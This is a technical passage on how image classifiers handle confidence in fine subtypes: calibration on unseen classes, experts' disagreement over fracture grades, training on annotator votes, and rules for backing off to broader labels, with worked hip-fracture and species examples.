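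The thousand classes gave this network both specific labels and more variety, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Specific labels do seem to produce more useful features. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) found that networks pretrained on the most specific labels of a larger ImageNet collection were more accurate on a later classification task than networks pretrained on broader ones, though this result doesn't cover confidence.

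### Vision-language models that have seen almost everything

CLIP-style vision-language models classify an image by comparing it with the text of each possible label, so they can use labels they weren't specifically trained on. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested 35 such models in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*. They fitted the temperature on broad labels such as "bag" and tested it on specific ones such as "backpack", then did the reverse. ECE fell considerably in both cases, almost as much as when they fitted and tested the temperature on labels at the same level.

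Su and colleagues contrast this success with their own result, but the two studies tested different things. Tu and colleagues gave the same classes broader or narrower names and didn't withhold any subtypes. Their models had trained on up to two billion images with text from the web, and had probably encountered most of the subtypes. Their results show that a temperature fitted on category answers can improve confidence in subtype answers, but not that it would still work for a subtype the model has never encountered.

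Further training on only some classes brings the problem back. In prompt tuning, developers leave CLIP unchanged and use a handful of images from some classes to learn a few extra text tokens that go before each label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, applied prompt tuning to CLIP using half of ImageNet's classes. A temperature fitted on those classes cut their ECE from 4.8 to 1.9 points but raised the ECE on the other classes from 1.6 to 3.9.

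These tests score the specific label, and some of the datasets cover only one category. In a set of car photographs, for example, every possible answer is a car model, so the confidence is already conditional on the photo showing a car. Wang and colleagues found that a tuned CLIP was more overconfident about cars in this set whose names were further from the tuning names in CLIP's text features. This is direct evidence of overconfidence about subtypes, although CLIP was still given the name of every possible answer.

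Calibration on classes left out of tuning depends on the tuning method. In *M-PFT*, Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on ten datasets. On these classes, the early method CoOp had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.6 points and the newer MMRL had 3.7, compared with about 4.5 for the original CLIP. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports almost the same figure for CoOp and only a marginal improvement from temperature scaling.

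Two repairs work better because they deal with the unfamiliar labels directly. Wang and colleagues raise the temperature for a label when tuning has moved its text features away from those of the tuned classes. This cut CoOp's ECE by an average of 6.8 points over 11 datasets. Ahamed and colleagues change the tuning so that the text features stay close to their original values and well apart from one another. This reduced CoOp's ECE on the left-out classes to 4.8 points, about the level of the original CLIP.

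### Placing an unknown species in a known genus

A classifier that must choose a known species is always wrong about an unknown one, however well calibrated it is otherwise. Hierarchical open-set classification lets it answer with a broader group instead. The classifier should name a known species if it can, and otherwise the narrowest known group that contains the organism, such as its genus or family. General back-off rules also give broader answers, but mostly when the model can't distinguish between known subtypes, whereas here the correct subtype may not be among them.

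Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025), in *ProHOC*, add an "unknown" branch at every fork of the label tree. Under "dog", for instance, the choices are the known breeds and "some other dog". The method has no images of unknown breeds to learn from, so it estimates the probability of that branch from two signs of doubt:

$$s = H + (1-q), \qquad P(\text{unknown}\mid\text{dog})=\frac{s}{s+q}$$

Here $q$ is the total probability that a breed classifier gives to the known dog breeds, and $H$ is the entropy of its probabilities among those breeds, which is higher when they are more evenly spread. Suppose there are two known breeds, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, and labels outside "dog" get the other 0.15. Then $q$ is 0.85, $H$ is about 0.69, and the unknown branch gets a probability of 0.50. If the two breeds instead had probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03, the unknown branch would get only 0.14.

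ProHOC multiplies this conditional probability by those on the path down to "dog" to get the overall probability of "some other dog". It then gives the answer with the smallest expected number of links to the truth.

ProHOC trains a separate network for each level of the tree instead of adding up the probabilities of the most specific labels. For unseen subtypes in the aircraft dataset, the separate networks predicted the right broader group 67.3% of the time, compared with 50.3% for adding up probabilities. On the other two datasets, the advantage was only 2 or 3 points. Adding up subtype probabilities keeps the levels consistent, but it can give a worse category answer when the true subtype isn't among the labels.

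On a set of species photographs with 721 known classes and 289 unknown ones, ProHOC placed 35.6% of the unknown organisms in exactly the right group, compared with 8.4% for an earlier method. But the unknown branch lowered accuracy on known species from 72.4% to 57.7%. The entropy in the formula is high both when a species is new and when two known species look alike, so ProHOC sometimes gives a broad answer for a species it could have named.

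*NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds objects in a picture and assigns the unknown ones to groups such as "animal". During training, the system temporarily removes a known class, such as giraffes, and has to place giraffes under "animal" using only the group's other members. It also learns how much room to leave around the known members for new ones. In a test with 60 known and 20 unknown classes, it chose the right group for 49.5% of the unknown objects it had found, against 17.8% for ProHOC, which usually answered just "object". Without the extra room, NEST's figure fell to 37.5%.

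Neither result shows whether such a system's confidence in a broad answer is reliable. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, tested this for ProHOC on the species photographs. ProHOC was more accurate at higher confidence when it named a known species, but when it answered "an unknown member of this group", its confidence was unrelated to whether that answer was exactly right.

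Confidence became useful again when the researchers asked only whether the organism was a known or unknown member of the group, and added up all the probabilities within that group. The model could often identify an insect's family, but could not distinguish a new member of that family from a known species it had failed to recognise.

Their new system, SemiHOC, uses these sums to learn from unlabelled photographs. When a group's total probability passes 95%, the system labels the photograph with that group and trains on it without choosing a species. Most of these labels were right at first. But as training continued, the system became overconfident and gave unknown species increasingly specific labels, so the researchers stopped it from adding new photographs to a group after the first wave.

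With 20 labelled photographs per species, SemiHOC's answers averaged 0.69 links from the correct answer, counting known and unknown species equally. A version without the unlabelled photographs averaged 0.76, and one trained on all the available labels averaged 0.71. However, the unlabelled photographs included the same unknown species as the test, so SemiHOC had trained on unlabelled pictures of them.

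## What should confidence mean when experts disagree about the subtype?

A model's accuracy is the rate at which its answers match the labels people recorded. Almost any expert would have recorded the same broad category, but a second expert might well have chosen a different subtype. Whether 60% is the right confidence in a subtype then depends on whose label the model is supposed to match.

### How often surgeons agree

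The usual measure of agreement between two observers is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that luck would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the observers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two surgeons grade 100 fractures as A1 or A2 and agree on 80. If each calls half the fractures A1, they would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If each calls 80 fractures A1, they would agree on 68 by chance, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.38. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

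In the AO/OTA scheme, 31A is a type, the grades of hip fracture are groups within it, and each group is divided into subgroups. Several studies have measured agreement at more than one level. In *Epidemiology of Adult Ankle Fractures* (Juto, Nilsson and Morberg, 2018), three observers independently classified more than 1,700 broken ankles. In *Reproducibility of Tronzo and AO/ASIF Classifications for Transtrochanteric Fractures* (Behrendt, Faleiro and colleagues, 2014), 20 doctors classified 30 intertrochanteric fractures. In *Femoral neck fracture* (Cazzato, Oliva and colleagues, 2022), six surgeons classified 150 fractures of the neck of the thighbone. *Validity of classification of distal radial fractures in the Swedish fracture register* (Bergvall, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2021) compared the register's wrist fracture entries with the classifications of a three-surgeon panel, as Brandt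 Knutsson and colleagues had done for the thighbone.

| | Broader labels | Finer labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle, between observers | 90–91% (type) | 75–81% (group), 65–75% (subgroup) |
| Thighbone, register against panel | 86%, kappa 0.83 (type) | 68%, kappa 0.65 (group) |
| Wrist, register against panel | 70%, kappa 0.48 (type) | 50%, kappa 0.41 (group) |
| Intertrochanteric, between doctors | kappa 0.70 (3 groups) | kappa 0.42 (9 subgroups) |
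| Neck of the thighbone, between surgeons | kappa 0.48 (3 groups) | kappa 0.30 (all subgroups) |

When two observers agreed on the type of an ankle fracture, they also agreed on the subgroup in roughly 71–83% of cases (subgroup agreement divided by type agreement). All three observers chose the same subgroup for only 56% of the fractures.

Experience made little difference to agreement. On the nine subgroups, Behrendt and colleagues found a kappa of 0.41 among specialists and 0.42 among residents. Surgeons also changed some of their own answers when Cazzato and colleagues repeated their test a month later. The average kappa between a surgeon's two sets of answers was 0.50 on the full scheme.

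Estimates of agreement on grades A1 to A3 vary. Behrendt's 0.70 comes from an older edition of the scheme. For the 2018 edition, Cazzato and colleagues cite a study by Chan and colleagues that found 0.48, but that study also used different doctors and X-rays. Even 0.48 means agreement on about two in three fractures if the grades are equally common, so disagreement among surgeons can't by itself explain why chatbots got only 23–40% of the grades right in the hip-fracture test.

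*Inter- and intra-observer agreement of the AO classification* (van Buijtenen, van Tunen and colleagues, 2015) found almost no drop in agreement from types to groups. Six observers classified 54 broken wrists, with a kappa of 0.49 for the three types and 0.48 for the eight groups. The researchers suggest that X-rays taken both before and after doctors set the bone gave the observers more detail. But Bergvall's panel also saw both kinds where available, and its members agreed much less on groups than on types.

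The choice of statistic probably matters more. Van Buijtenen and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. With their quadratic weights and eight ordered groups, if one observer chooses A2 and another chooses A3, that counts as 1 − (1/7)², or 98% agreement. Splitting a type into groups can therefore hardly lower the score. Bergvall and colleagues argue that weighting doesn't suit fracture classes because they are names, not points on a scale. When van Buijtenen's observers only had to divide 152 severe type C fractures into three groups, kappa was 0.27.

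### Three causes of the same doubt

Suppose a model is nearly certain that a fracture is intertrochanteric, and gives subtype A1 60% and A2 40%. This split could have any of three causes, and the best answer is different for each.

The image may lack the information needed to identify the subtype. If the angle of the X-ray hides the inner side of the bone, no reader can tell whether there is another fragment there. A useful answer would be "intertrochanteric, A1 or A2; a CT scan could help decide". *JUCAL* (2026) explains that more training examples don't reduce this kind of uncertainty, but that measuring something extra can.

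The boundary between the subtypes may be vague. Bergvall and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement about wrist fractures to the scheme's lack of a clear definition of comminution, which is how far the bone has broken into small pieces. A CT scan may not resolve this. In studies they cite, CT revealed more fracture lines running into the joint but barely improved agreement, perhaps because the extra detail raised new questions. When the boundary is vague, the model should answer that the fracture lies on the border between two groups. Training can teach it how experts tend to split on such cases, but only a clearer definition would remove the doubt.

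Finally, the model may not have learned to tell the grades apart, even though surgeons would all grade the fracture A1. The model should then say that it can't grade the fracture and refer the case to a surgeon, because calling the fracture ambiguous would be false. More training can remove this doubt if the labels include the grade, not just "intertrochanteric".

The 60% and 40% alone don't show which cause is responsible, but a panel of experts can help. If the experts all agree, the problem lies with the model. If they disagree over the X-ray but agree after a CT scan, the X-ray lacked information. If they still disagree after the scan, that suggests a vague boundary, although some of the disagreement may come from surgeons' own inconsistency. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) proposes a measure that also counts explicit "can't solve" answers, so that an unreadable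 case doesn't look the same as two classes that are hard to tell apart. *Not All Confusion Is Equal* (2026) attempts a similar diagnosis of a model's confusion among ten aircraft classes, separating pairs that are similar in size from pairs whose boundary the model hasn't trained on enough.

Subtypes that look alike can belong to different categories. In the wrist scheme, A3 and C2 belong to different types but differ only in whether a fracture line enters the joint. If a model can't detect whether the line enters the joint, the type is as uncertain as the group. Of the 64 wrist fractures on which the register and the panel disagreed, 38 were between two classes that a single yes-or-no question can distinguish.

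### Three surgeons say A1 and two say A2

Suppose five surgeons grade the same intertrochanteric fracture, and three choose A1 and two choose A2. How confident a model should be in A1 depends on what it has to predict.

If the model has to predict which label one more surgeon would record, as when a single doctor enters the grade in a register, 60% is a reasonable estimate. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, checked this kind of estimate on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority about 63% of the time when the five split three to two over a finding, and about 95% of the time when the five were unanimous.

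If the model has to predict the majority verdict of five new surgeons, its confidence in A1 should be about 68%. That is the chance that at least three of the five choose A1, if 60% of all surgeons would do so and they vote independently. For a panel of 25, it would be about 85%. A large panel's verdict is easier to predict than one surgeon's opinion, even though the fracture is just as ambiguous.

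Real panels often discuss their difficult cases, which makes the calculation less exact. The Swedish panels had to discuss 36 of 118 thighbone fractures and 95 of 128 wrist fractures to settle them. Some datasets use an adjudicator to break ties, but Elangovan and colleagues advise treating the adjudicator's label as one more opinion, because a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise.

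If the model has to predict what surgeons will find when they operate, the votes don't determine the right confidence. Suppose that 70% of fractures with this appearance have a fragment that the X-ray hid, which makes them A2. The right confidence in A1 is then 30%, so 60% is twice as high as it should be. Surgeons who read the same X-ray can all make the same mistake. According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), when experts' labels contain errors, neither a majority vote nor a larger test set necessarily removes the resulting bias from measured calibration.

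The same problem arises with biopsies. *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2025) models pathologists' diagnoses of colon polyps to capture expert uncertainty about whether a patient will develop cancer. A diagnosis and a later cancer are different events, so a model could be calibrated for one but not the other.

Five votes are also a small sample. If three of five surgeons say A1, the share of all surgeons who would say so could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 88%. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) notes that, for online comments rated by five people, even a model that knew how the whole pool of raters would divide couldn't match the five sampled labels exactly.

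For choosing an implant, the most useful target for a model's confidence is what the surgeon finds at operation, because the implant has to hold the actual fracture. But if the boundary between two grades is vague, an operation can't reveal a true grade, and the best available target is probably how experts' opinions are divided.

Contested cases can also hide how weak a model is. Elangovan and colleagues asked Gemini 3 whether chest X-rays showed medical support devices. When the five radiologists agreed, the model was right 72% of the time and the independent radiologists 98%. When the five split three to two, the model was right 62% of the time and the independent radiologists 67%. These are yes-or-no findings rather than subtypes, but a test of fine grades with many split votes could likewise make a poor model look nearly as good as a surgeon.

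### Training on the votes

Most datasets keep only the majority label, which encourages overconfidence. Suppose surgeons would split 60–40 in favour of A1 on each of 1,000 X-rays. If a large panel labels each X-ray and only the majority label is recorded, nearly all the labels are A1, and a model minimises its log loss with a confidence in A1 close to 100%. If one randomly chosen surgeon labels each X-ray, about 600 labels are A1 and 400 are A2, and the best confidence in A1 is about 60%.

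Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, showed this effect in simulated data where the labels for one group of cases split 70–30. Temperature scaling fitted to the majority labels reduced expected calibration error (ECE) against those labels from 3.3 to 1.1 points, but raised it against individual labels from 6.3 to 9.6 points. They then used small photographs of ten kinds of object, each labelled by about 51 people. One classifier's ECE against individual labels was 4.3 points when the temperature was fitted to the majority labels and 1.5 points when it was fitted to all the votes. Fitting it to one random vote per photograph worked as well as using all the votes. For skin lesions, fitting to the votes cut ECE from 18.7 to 9.8 points, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers simulated the dermatologists.

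One vote per image is enough to set a single temperature, but not to learn which images experts disagree about. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports that matching the spread of labels takes a few annotators per item, while ranking items by how uncertain people are about them takes many.

*SCALE* (Liu and Hassanpour, 2026) tested training on expert agreement, using real subtypes. It used 3,152 images of colon polyps, each labelled by seven pathologists. Every image shows either a hyperplastic polyp or a sessile serrated adenoma, which can turn into cancer, so the model's confidence is already conditional on the category.

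The researchers trained simple classifiers on features from eight image models. One version softened the training labels according to how far the pathologists agreed, so that a split vote no longer counted as a certain answer. Their own method, SCALE, doesn't need several pathologists. It creates artificial borderline cases by blending the features of a clear example of each kind, and softens their labels according to the blend. The average results were:

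| | ECE, all images | ECE, closest votes (4–3) |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.5 points | 19.1 points |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1 points | 17.5 points |
| All labels softened equally | 3.0 points | 15.1 points |
| Labels softened by real agreement | 2.8 points | 12.3 points |
| SCALE | 3.0 points | 13.5 points |

When at least six pathologists agreed, no unadjusted model had an ECE above 3.5 points, so the overall ECE was low despite a much larger error on the contested images. Softening the labels reduced that error without making the models noticeably worse at telling the two kinds of polyp apart.

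The 4–3 figures probably overstate the calibration error because they come from only 164 test images sorted into 15 groups. If the confidences were spread evenly across those groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 9 points by chance.

Liu and Hassanpour also measured ECE against the majority label. On cases where the vote was 4–3, a model that matched the vote exactly would give the majority label 57% confidence. It would be scored as correct every time, so its ECE would be 43 points. The drop in ECE from 19.1 to 12.3 points therefore shows that the models were better calibrated to the majority label, but it doesn't show that their confidence came closer to how the pathologists' votes were split.

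Measuring that takes a score that uses all the votes. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the share of people who chose each label, $p_k$, with the model's probability for it, $q_k$:

$$D=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

For the fracture that split surgeons 60–40 between A1 and A2, a model that gives A1 60% and A2 40% scores 0, the best possible score, and one that gives them 95% and 5% scores 0.56. A model that gives A1 60%, A2 1% and A3 39% scores 1.48, because it puts 39% on a grade that no surgeon chose. This model has the same ECE as the one that scores 0, since both give their first choice 60%.

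Pavlovic and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten and synthetic digits, using labels from 480 people who could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit. They compared training on the full spread of answers with training on the majority label from the same people, so that corrected labels could not explain the difference. Keeping the spread improved accuracy somewhat, but it mainly improved calibration on the images people found difficult.

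## Can an existing classifier back off to the level it can support?

A trained classifier can give broader answers without retraining if its labels form a tree. The simplest rule is to add the probabilities of the subtypes under each broader label to get that label's probability, then return the narrowest label whose probability reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose a classifier gives a hip X-ray a probability of 0.45 for A1, 0.35 for A2, 0.08 for A3, 0.02 for subtrochanteric and 0.10 for intracapsular. Adding the probabilities within each broader category gives 0.88 for intertrochanteric, 0.90 for extracapsular and 1.00 for hip fracture. At a threshold of 0.85, no single grade qualifies, so the answer is "intertrochanteric". At 0.89 it would be "extracapsular", and at 0.95 only "hip fracture".

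Now suppose the classifier is overconfident and gives A1 0.90, although only 45% of fractures with this appearance are A1. The rule then names the grade and is wrong more than half the time. Because it uses only the classifier's probabilities, it can't correct for overconfidence about subtypes. A threshold of 0.92 would prevent this mistake, but it would also reduce the answer for the first X-ray to "hip fracture", even though the probabilities for that X-ray were sound.

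Davis describes a repair that uses labelled examples to estimate, for each label in the tree, how often the label is right when its summed score has a given value. The rule then compares that estimate, instead of the score itself, with the threshold. If A1 is right only 45% of the time when its score is 0.90, the rule moves up to the category. The repair needs enough labelled examples of every grade to make the estimates reliable.

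### Maximising detail under an accuracy target

A threshold of 0.85 is arbitrary, and users are more likely to know what accuracy they need. In 2012, Jia Deng and colleagues started from that required accuracy. Their algorithm, DARTS (Dual Accuracy Reward Trade-off Search), maximises a reward for specific answers while meeting the accuracy requirement, according to *Instance-preserving graded semantic reporting for surgical action triplets* (2026).

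The reward for a right answer is the information it carries. If the tree has $N$ leaves and a label $v$ covers $n_v$ of them, the reward is $r_v=\log_2(N/n_v)$. A wrong answer earns nothing. DARTS adds a constant bonus, $\lambda$, for being right at any level, and returns the label with the highest expected total:

$$(r_v+\lambda)\,P(v)$$

With no bonus, specific answers do well even if they are often wrong. A large bonus favours broad, safe answers. DARTS searches for the smallest bonus that meets the accuracy target on labelled images. The hip tree has six leaves, so the scores for the first X-ray are:

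| | Reward | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.58 | **1.16** | 1.61 | 5.66 |
| Intertrochanteric | 1.00 | 0.88 | **1.76** | 9.68 |
| Extracapsular | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.43 | 9.53 |
| Hip fracture | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | **10.00** |

Overconfidence about subtypes does less damage with DARTS than with a fixed threshold, because it lowers accuracy on the labelled images, and the search then produces a larger bonus. But the same bonus applies to every image, so answers also become broader where the classifier's probabilities were sound. The accuracy target also covers all answers together, so DARTS could meet a 90% target with categories that are nearly always right and grades that are often wrong.

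### Climbing from the likeliest subtype

Goren and colleagues' method, hierarchical selective classification, first applies temperature scaling and adds up the probabilities. It then climbs the tree from the most likely leaf, the classifier's best guess, and stops at the first label whose probability reaches the threshold. In one of their examples, a classifier wrongly labels an image "golden retriever" with a probability of 0.29. With any threshold above 0.29, the method replaces the wrong breed with a correct broader label.

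Climbing usually gives the same answer as picking the narrowest label above the threshold, but the two can differ when the most likely leaf lies outside the most likely category. Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a probability of 0.40 for a displaced intracapsular fracture and 0.20 for each of the intertrochanteric subtypes A1, A2 and A3. At a threshold of 0.35, both rules return "displaced intracapsular fracture". At 0.55, the narrowest-label rule returns "intertrochanteric" (0.60), while climbing goes past "intracapsular" (0.40) to "hip fracture". If the first answer was right, raising the threshold has made the narrowest-label rule wrong. Under climbing, a higher threshold can make a right answer vaguer but never wrong, because every label above a right answer is also right.

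Goren and colleagues score the results with two measures. Risk is the share of answers that are neither the true leaf nor a broader label containing it. Coverage is how specific the answers are, on a scale from 0 at the top of the tree to 1 at the leaves:

$$\text{coverage}(v)=1-\frac{\log n_v}{\log N}$$

On the hip tree, coverage is 1 for a grade, 0.39 for "intertrochanteric" and 0 for "hip fracture". Coverage depends only on the number of leaves, so "dog" scores lower the more breeds a tree lists, even if the user only wants to know whether the animal is a dog.

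Raising the threshold lowers both risk and coverage. One ImageNet classifier had a risk of 13% when it named a leaf every time. A threshold of 0.77 cut the risk to 4%, with coverage at 0.8.

The method can also work out the threshold from a target accuracy, using labelled images that the classifier did not train on:

1. For each image, find the lowest threshold at which climbing gives a right answer. If the first X-ray shows an A1 fracture, any threshold will do. If it shows an A2, the threshold must exceed 0.45 so that the rule climbs past A1. If the fracture is subtrochanteric, it must exceed 0.88.
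2. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest.
3. For a target of 90% and $n$ images, take the one in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up. With 99 images, that is the 90th.

A new image from the same source then has about a 90% chance of needing a threshold no higher than this one, in which case climbing gives a correct answer. Because the labelled images are only a sample, accuracy is guaranteed only to fall within some margin of the target with a chosen probability. For a probability of 90%, the margin is about 5 points with 99 labelled images and 0.7 points with 5,000.

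Goren and colleagues tested the method on 1,115 ImageNet classifiers. They plotted risk against coverage for each one and measured the area under the curve, where a smaller area means a better trade-off. Compared with a system that can only name a leaf or abstain, climbing reduced the area by an average of 15%, and picking the most specific label above the threshold reduced it by 7%. For six species classifiers, the reductions were 24% and 10%.

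They also compared their threshold with DARTS, using 5,000 labelled images and repeating each test 1,000 times. At a 95% target, DARTS missed the target accuracy by an average of 0.69 points and climbing missed it by 0.02, with almost the same coverage (0.74 and 0.76). The 0.02 must be an average over many samples, because a single sample would miss by about a quarter of a point by chance alone. At a 99% target, climbing kept much more detail than DARTS, with a coverage of 0.40 compared with 0.22, but still gave up most of it.

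The classifier's training mattered too. CLIP models with a final layer trained on ImageNet improved the trade-off by more than 40% over ordinary models of the same design. CLIP models without that layer did much worse and were also worse at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

Climbing also gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than abstaining at almost every level of coverage. But this ECE is measured on the system's final answers, many of which are broad. Climbing doesn't change the classifier's conditional subtype confidence, so the lower ECE doesn't mean that the classifier has become better at judging its own grades.

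Later work has looked at what counts as a good answer. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) studies the best decision rule for each measure of success. The choice of measure alone can determine whether a classifier should back off. If every true label earns full marks, "hip fracture" is always the best answer, but if only the most specific labels earn marks, backing off never helps. *Instance-preserving graded semantic reporting for surgical action triplets* points out that the correctness of a report with several fields depends on the combination of fields shown. A report of "left hip, intertrochanteric" is right only if both parts are, so a threshold that suits each field alone is too lenient for the whole report.

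### Conformal prediction on a label tree

Conformal prediction, which *FRAC-MAS* used to list possible fracture types, returns a set of labels with a guaranteed chance of including the true one. Coverage here means this chance, not how specific the answer is. When labels form a tree, a broad label can stand for all the leaves under it.

Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, set the threshold much as Goren and colleagues do. For each held-out case, they climb from the most likely leaf until they reach a label that contains the true one, and record that label's probability. For 90% coverage, they set the threshold so that about 90% of the recorded probabilities are at or below it. For a new case, they climb from the most likely leaf until a label's probability reaches the threshold. Because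 one step up the tree can add many leaves, which would push coverage well above 90%, they sometimes use the narrower of the last two labels, as decided by a random draw.

The results show how costly it can be to express doubt as a single broad label. The last three columns give the average number of leaves in an answer at 90% coverage:

| | Leaves in the tree | Likeliest leaf is right | Any set of leaves | One label from the tree | Up to three labels |
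|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 | 88% | 1.5 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 256 | 76% | 1.9 | 44.7 | 20.3 |
| DBpedia (texts) | 219 | 94% | 0.9 | 26.6 | 17.7 |
| PlantCLEF 2015 (plants) | 1,000 | 42% | 25.5 | 520.9 | 389.7 |

On the plants, sets chosen freely from the species contained about 26, but a single label from the tree had to cover 521 of the 1,000 species on average. The tree has only three levels (family, genus and species), and the classifier often confuses plants from different families. For one photograph of bird's-foot trefoil, the single label was the top of the tree, which rules out no species. When up to three labels were allowed, the answer was three yellow-flowered species, including the right one. Backing off works well only if the classifier tends to confuse subtypes within the same category, but as the wrist fractures showed, subtypes that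 look alike can belong to different categories.

A target below the classifier's own accuracy can make answers both vaguer and less often right. In the DBpedia row, the classifier's most likely leaf was right 94% of the time, but the single-label method's answers covered about 27 leaves on average and were right only 90% of the time. The random draw is designed to reach exactly 90%, which sometimes means returning an empty set. Empty sets are also why the free sets average less than one leaf.

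In *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025) allow an answer to mix broad and narrow labels. Among the answers with the required coverage, their method searches for the one with the lowest penalty, which is the number of labels plus $\beta$ times the number of leaves they cover. Suppose the answer for the first X-ray needs a total probability of 0.75. "Intertrochanteric" is one label covering three leaves, so its penalty is $1+3\beta$. "A1 or A2", with a probability of 0.80, has a penalty of $2+2\beta$, which is lower whenever $\beta$ is above 1. "A1 or A2" is also more useful to a surgeon following British guidance, because the guidance recommends the same implant for both grades.

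The real method divides the leaves into groups in many ways and calibrates a separate threshold for each division on held-out data, rather than treating the classifier's probabilities as coverage. Because it picks the answer with the lowest penalty afterwards, it also corrects for that choice. In a preliminary user study, people tended to prefer the resulting answers to ordinary lists of leaves.

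### Why a 90% guarantee can fail for a rare subtype

Like the guarantee in *FRAC-MAS*, all of these guarantees hold only on average over all cases. Suppose a system answers 1,000 X-rays, 50 of which show a rare grade. If its answers include the true grade for 880 of the other 950 X-rays but only 20 of the rare ones, it reaches exactly 90% overall while failing on 60% of the rare cases.

*Fair Risk Control* (2024) points out that coverage can also vary with the answer given. For example, a system could return "intertrochanteric" for 690 X-rays and be right on 99% of them, then return a grade for the other 310 and be right on 70%. It would also reach the promised 90% overall, but its grades would fall well below that. The paper therefore requires the same coverage whichever label the system returns.

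Mortier and colleagues found a sign of this imbalance. They measured the correlation between an answer's size and whether it contained the truth, which should be near zero if broad and narrow answers are equally reliable. For single labels, the correlation was between 0.06 and 0.14 on five datasets. On the plant dataset, which had the most subtypes and the least accurate classifier, it was 0.34, with broad answers right more often than narrow ones.

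A separate threshold for each subtype would help, but rare subtypes have few cases to set it with. With 29 held-out A3 fractures, the total number in the hip-fracture test, a 90% target would set the threshold at the 27th lowest value. The true coverage for A3 could easily be anywhere from 80% to 97%, depending on which 29 cases were sampled. A subtype missing from the held-out data has no coverage guarantee.

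### How wildlife tools name a genus or family

Some widely used wildlife tools already back off to broader groups. Google's *SpeciesNet* labels pictures from camera traps, which are cameras triggered by an animal's movement. One model finds the animals and another chooses among more than 2,000 labels. If no earlier step settles the answer, a "rollup" moves the scores up to the first broader group whose score is high enough, which can be a genus, family, order, class or simply "animal". Google says it would rather return a broader group with confidence than risk naming the wrong species.

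Location can also trigger a rollup. If the most likely species doesn't occur in the country where the user took the picture, SpeciesNet moves up to a group that does. Because location adds evidence that isn't in the picture, this can correct some confident mistakes that a threshold would let through.

Birch and Morris (2026), in *Where wild things roam*, report that SpeciesNet names a species 83% of the time and that 94.5% of those answers are right, so it names the correct species in about 78% of cases. They don't give the accuracy of the broader answers, or say how often the likeliest species would have been right in the other 17%. Without that second figure, we can't tell whether the tool backs off when it needs to or withholds correct species names.

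Answers at varying levels also make more work for users. According to AddaxAI Connect, a program that handles SpeciesNet's output, the same animal may come back as "red fox", "vulpes", "canidae", "carnivora" or "mammalia". The program has users supply a table that matches labels at each level to the names they want, which it searches from the narrowest level up. Someone counting foxes still has to decide how to treat an animal labeled only "canidae".

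iNaturalist, a website and app on which people share photographs of wild organisms, shows a broad recommendation above its list of likely species. To find it, iNaturalist looks for a common ancestor among the model's top results, and then uses records of nearby sightings to adjust the suggestions. A member of the team explained that iNaturalist rolls scores up the tree to find a broader suggestion with a higher combined score. The reader sees both the group and the candidate species, which conveys more than either would alone. But the likeliest species can belong to a different genus from the recommended one, for the same reason that climbing and picking the narrowest label can disagree.

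In early figures from iNaturalist's *Identification Tool Suggestions*, the model's first species suggestion was right 57% of the time. The tool could offer a broader answer, a common ancestor, for 77% of photographs, and that answer was right 93% of the time. About 72% of all photographs therefore got a correct broad recommendation. The 57% and 93% aren't directly comparable, because the 93% leaves out photographs for which the tool wasn't confident enough to recommend anything.

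Some species have too few photographs for iNaturalist's model to learn. According to *Vision Model Updates*, from 2019 the training process pooled these photographs at the genus or a higher level until there were enough, and the model learned each pooled group as a separate label. This does more than add up scores, because the model can recognise a genus from species that have no label of their own. SpeciesNet also has labels for some broad groups, such as the cat family.

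### Multiplying category and subtype probabilities

Another way to use the tree is to train a second network on the categories alone and combine the two. Jain, Karthik and Gandhi (2023), in *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification*, multiply each subtype's probability from the first network, $q_i$, by its category's probability from the second, $r_{c(i)}$, and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

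$$s_i=\frac{q_i\,r_{c(i)}}{\sum_j q_j\,r_{c(j)}}$$

On photographs of 1,010 species in 72 genera, this cut the error rate from 36.4% to 35.3%, and the remaining mistakes were closer to the correct species in the tree. The gain was larger when species labels were scarce. When only ten photographs per species had species labels but all photographs had genus labels, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 33.3%.

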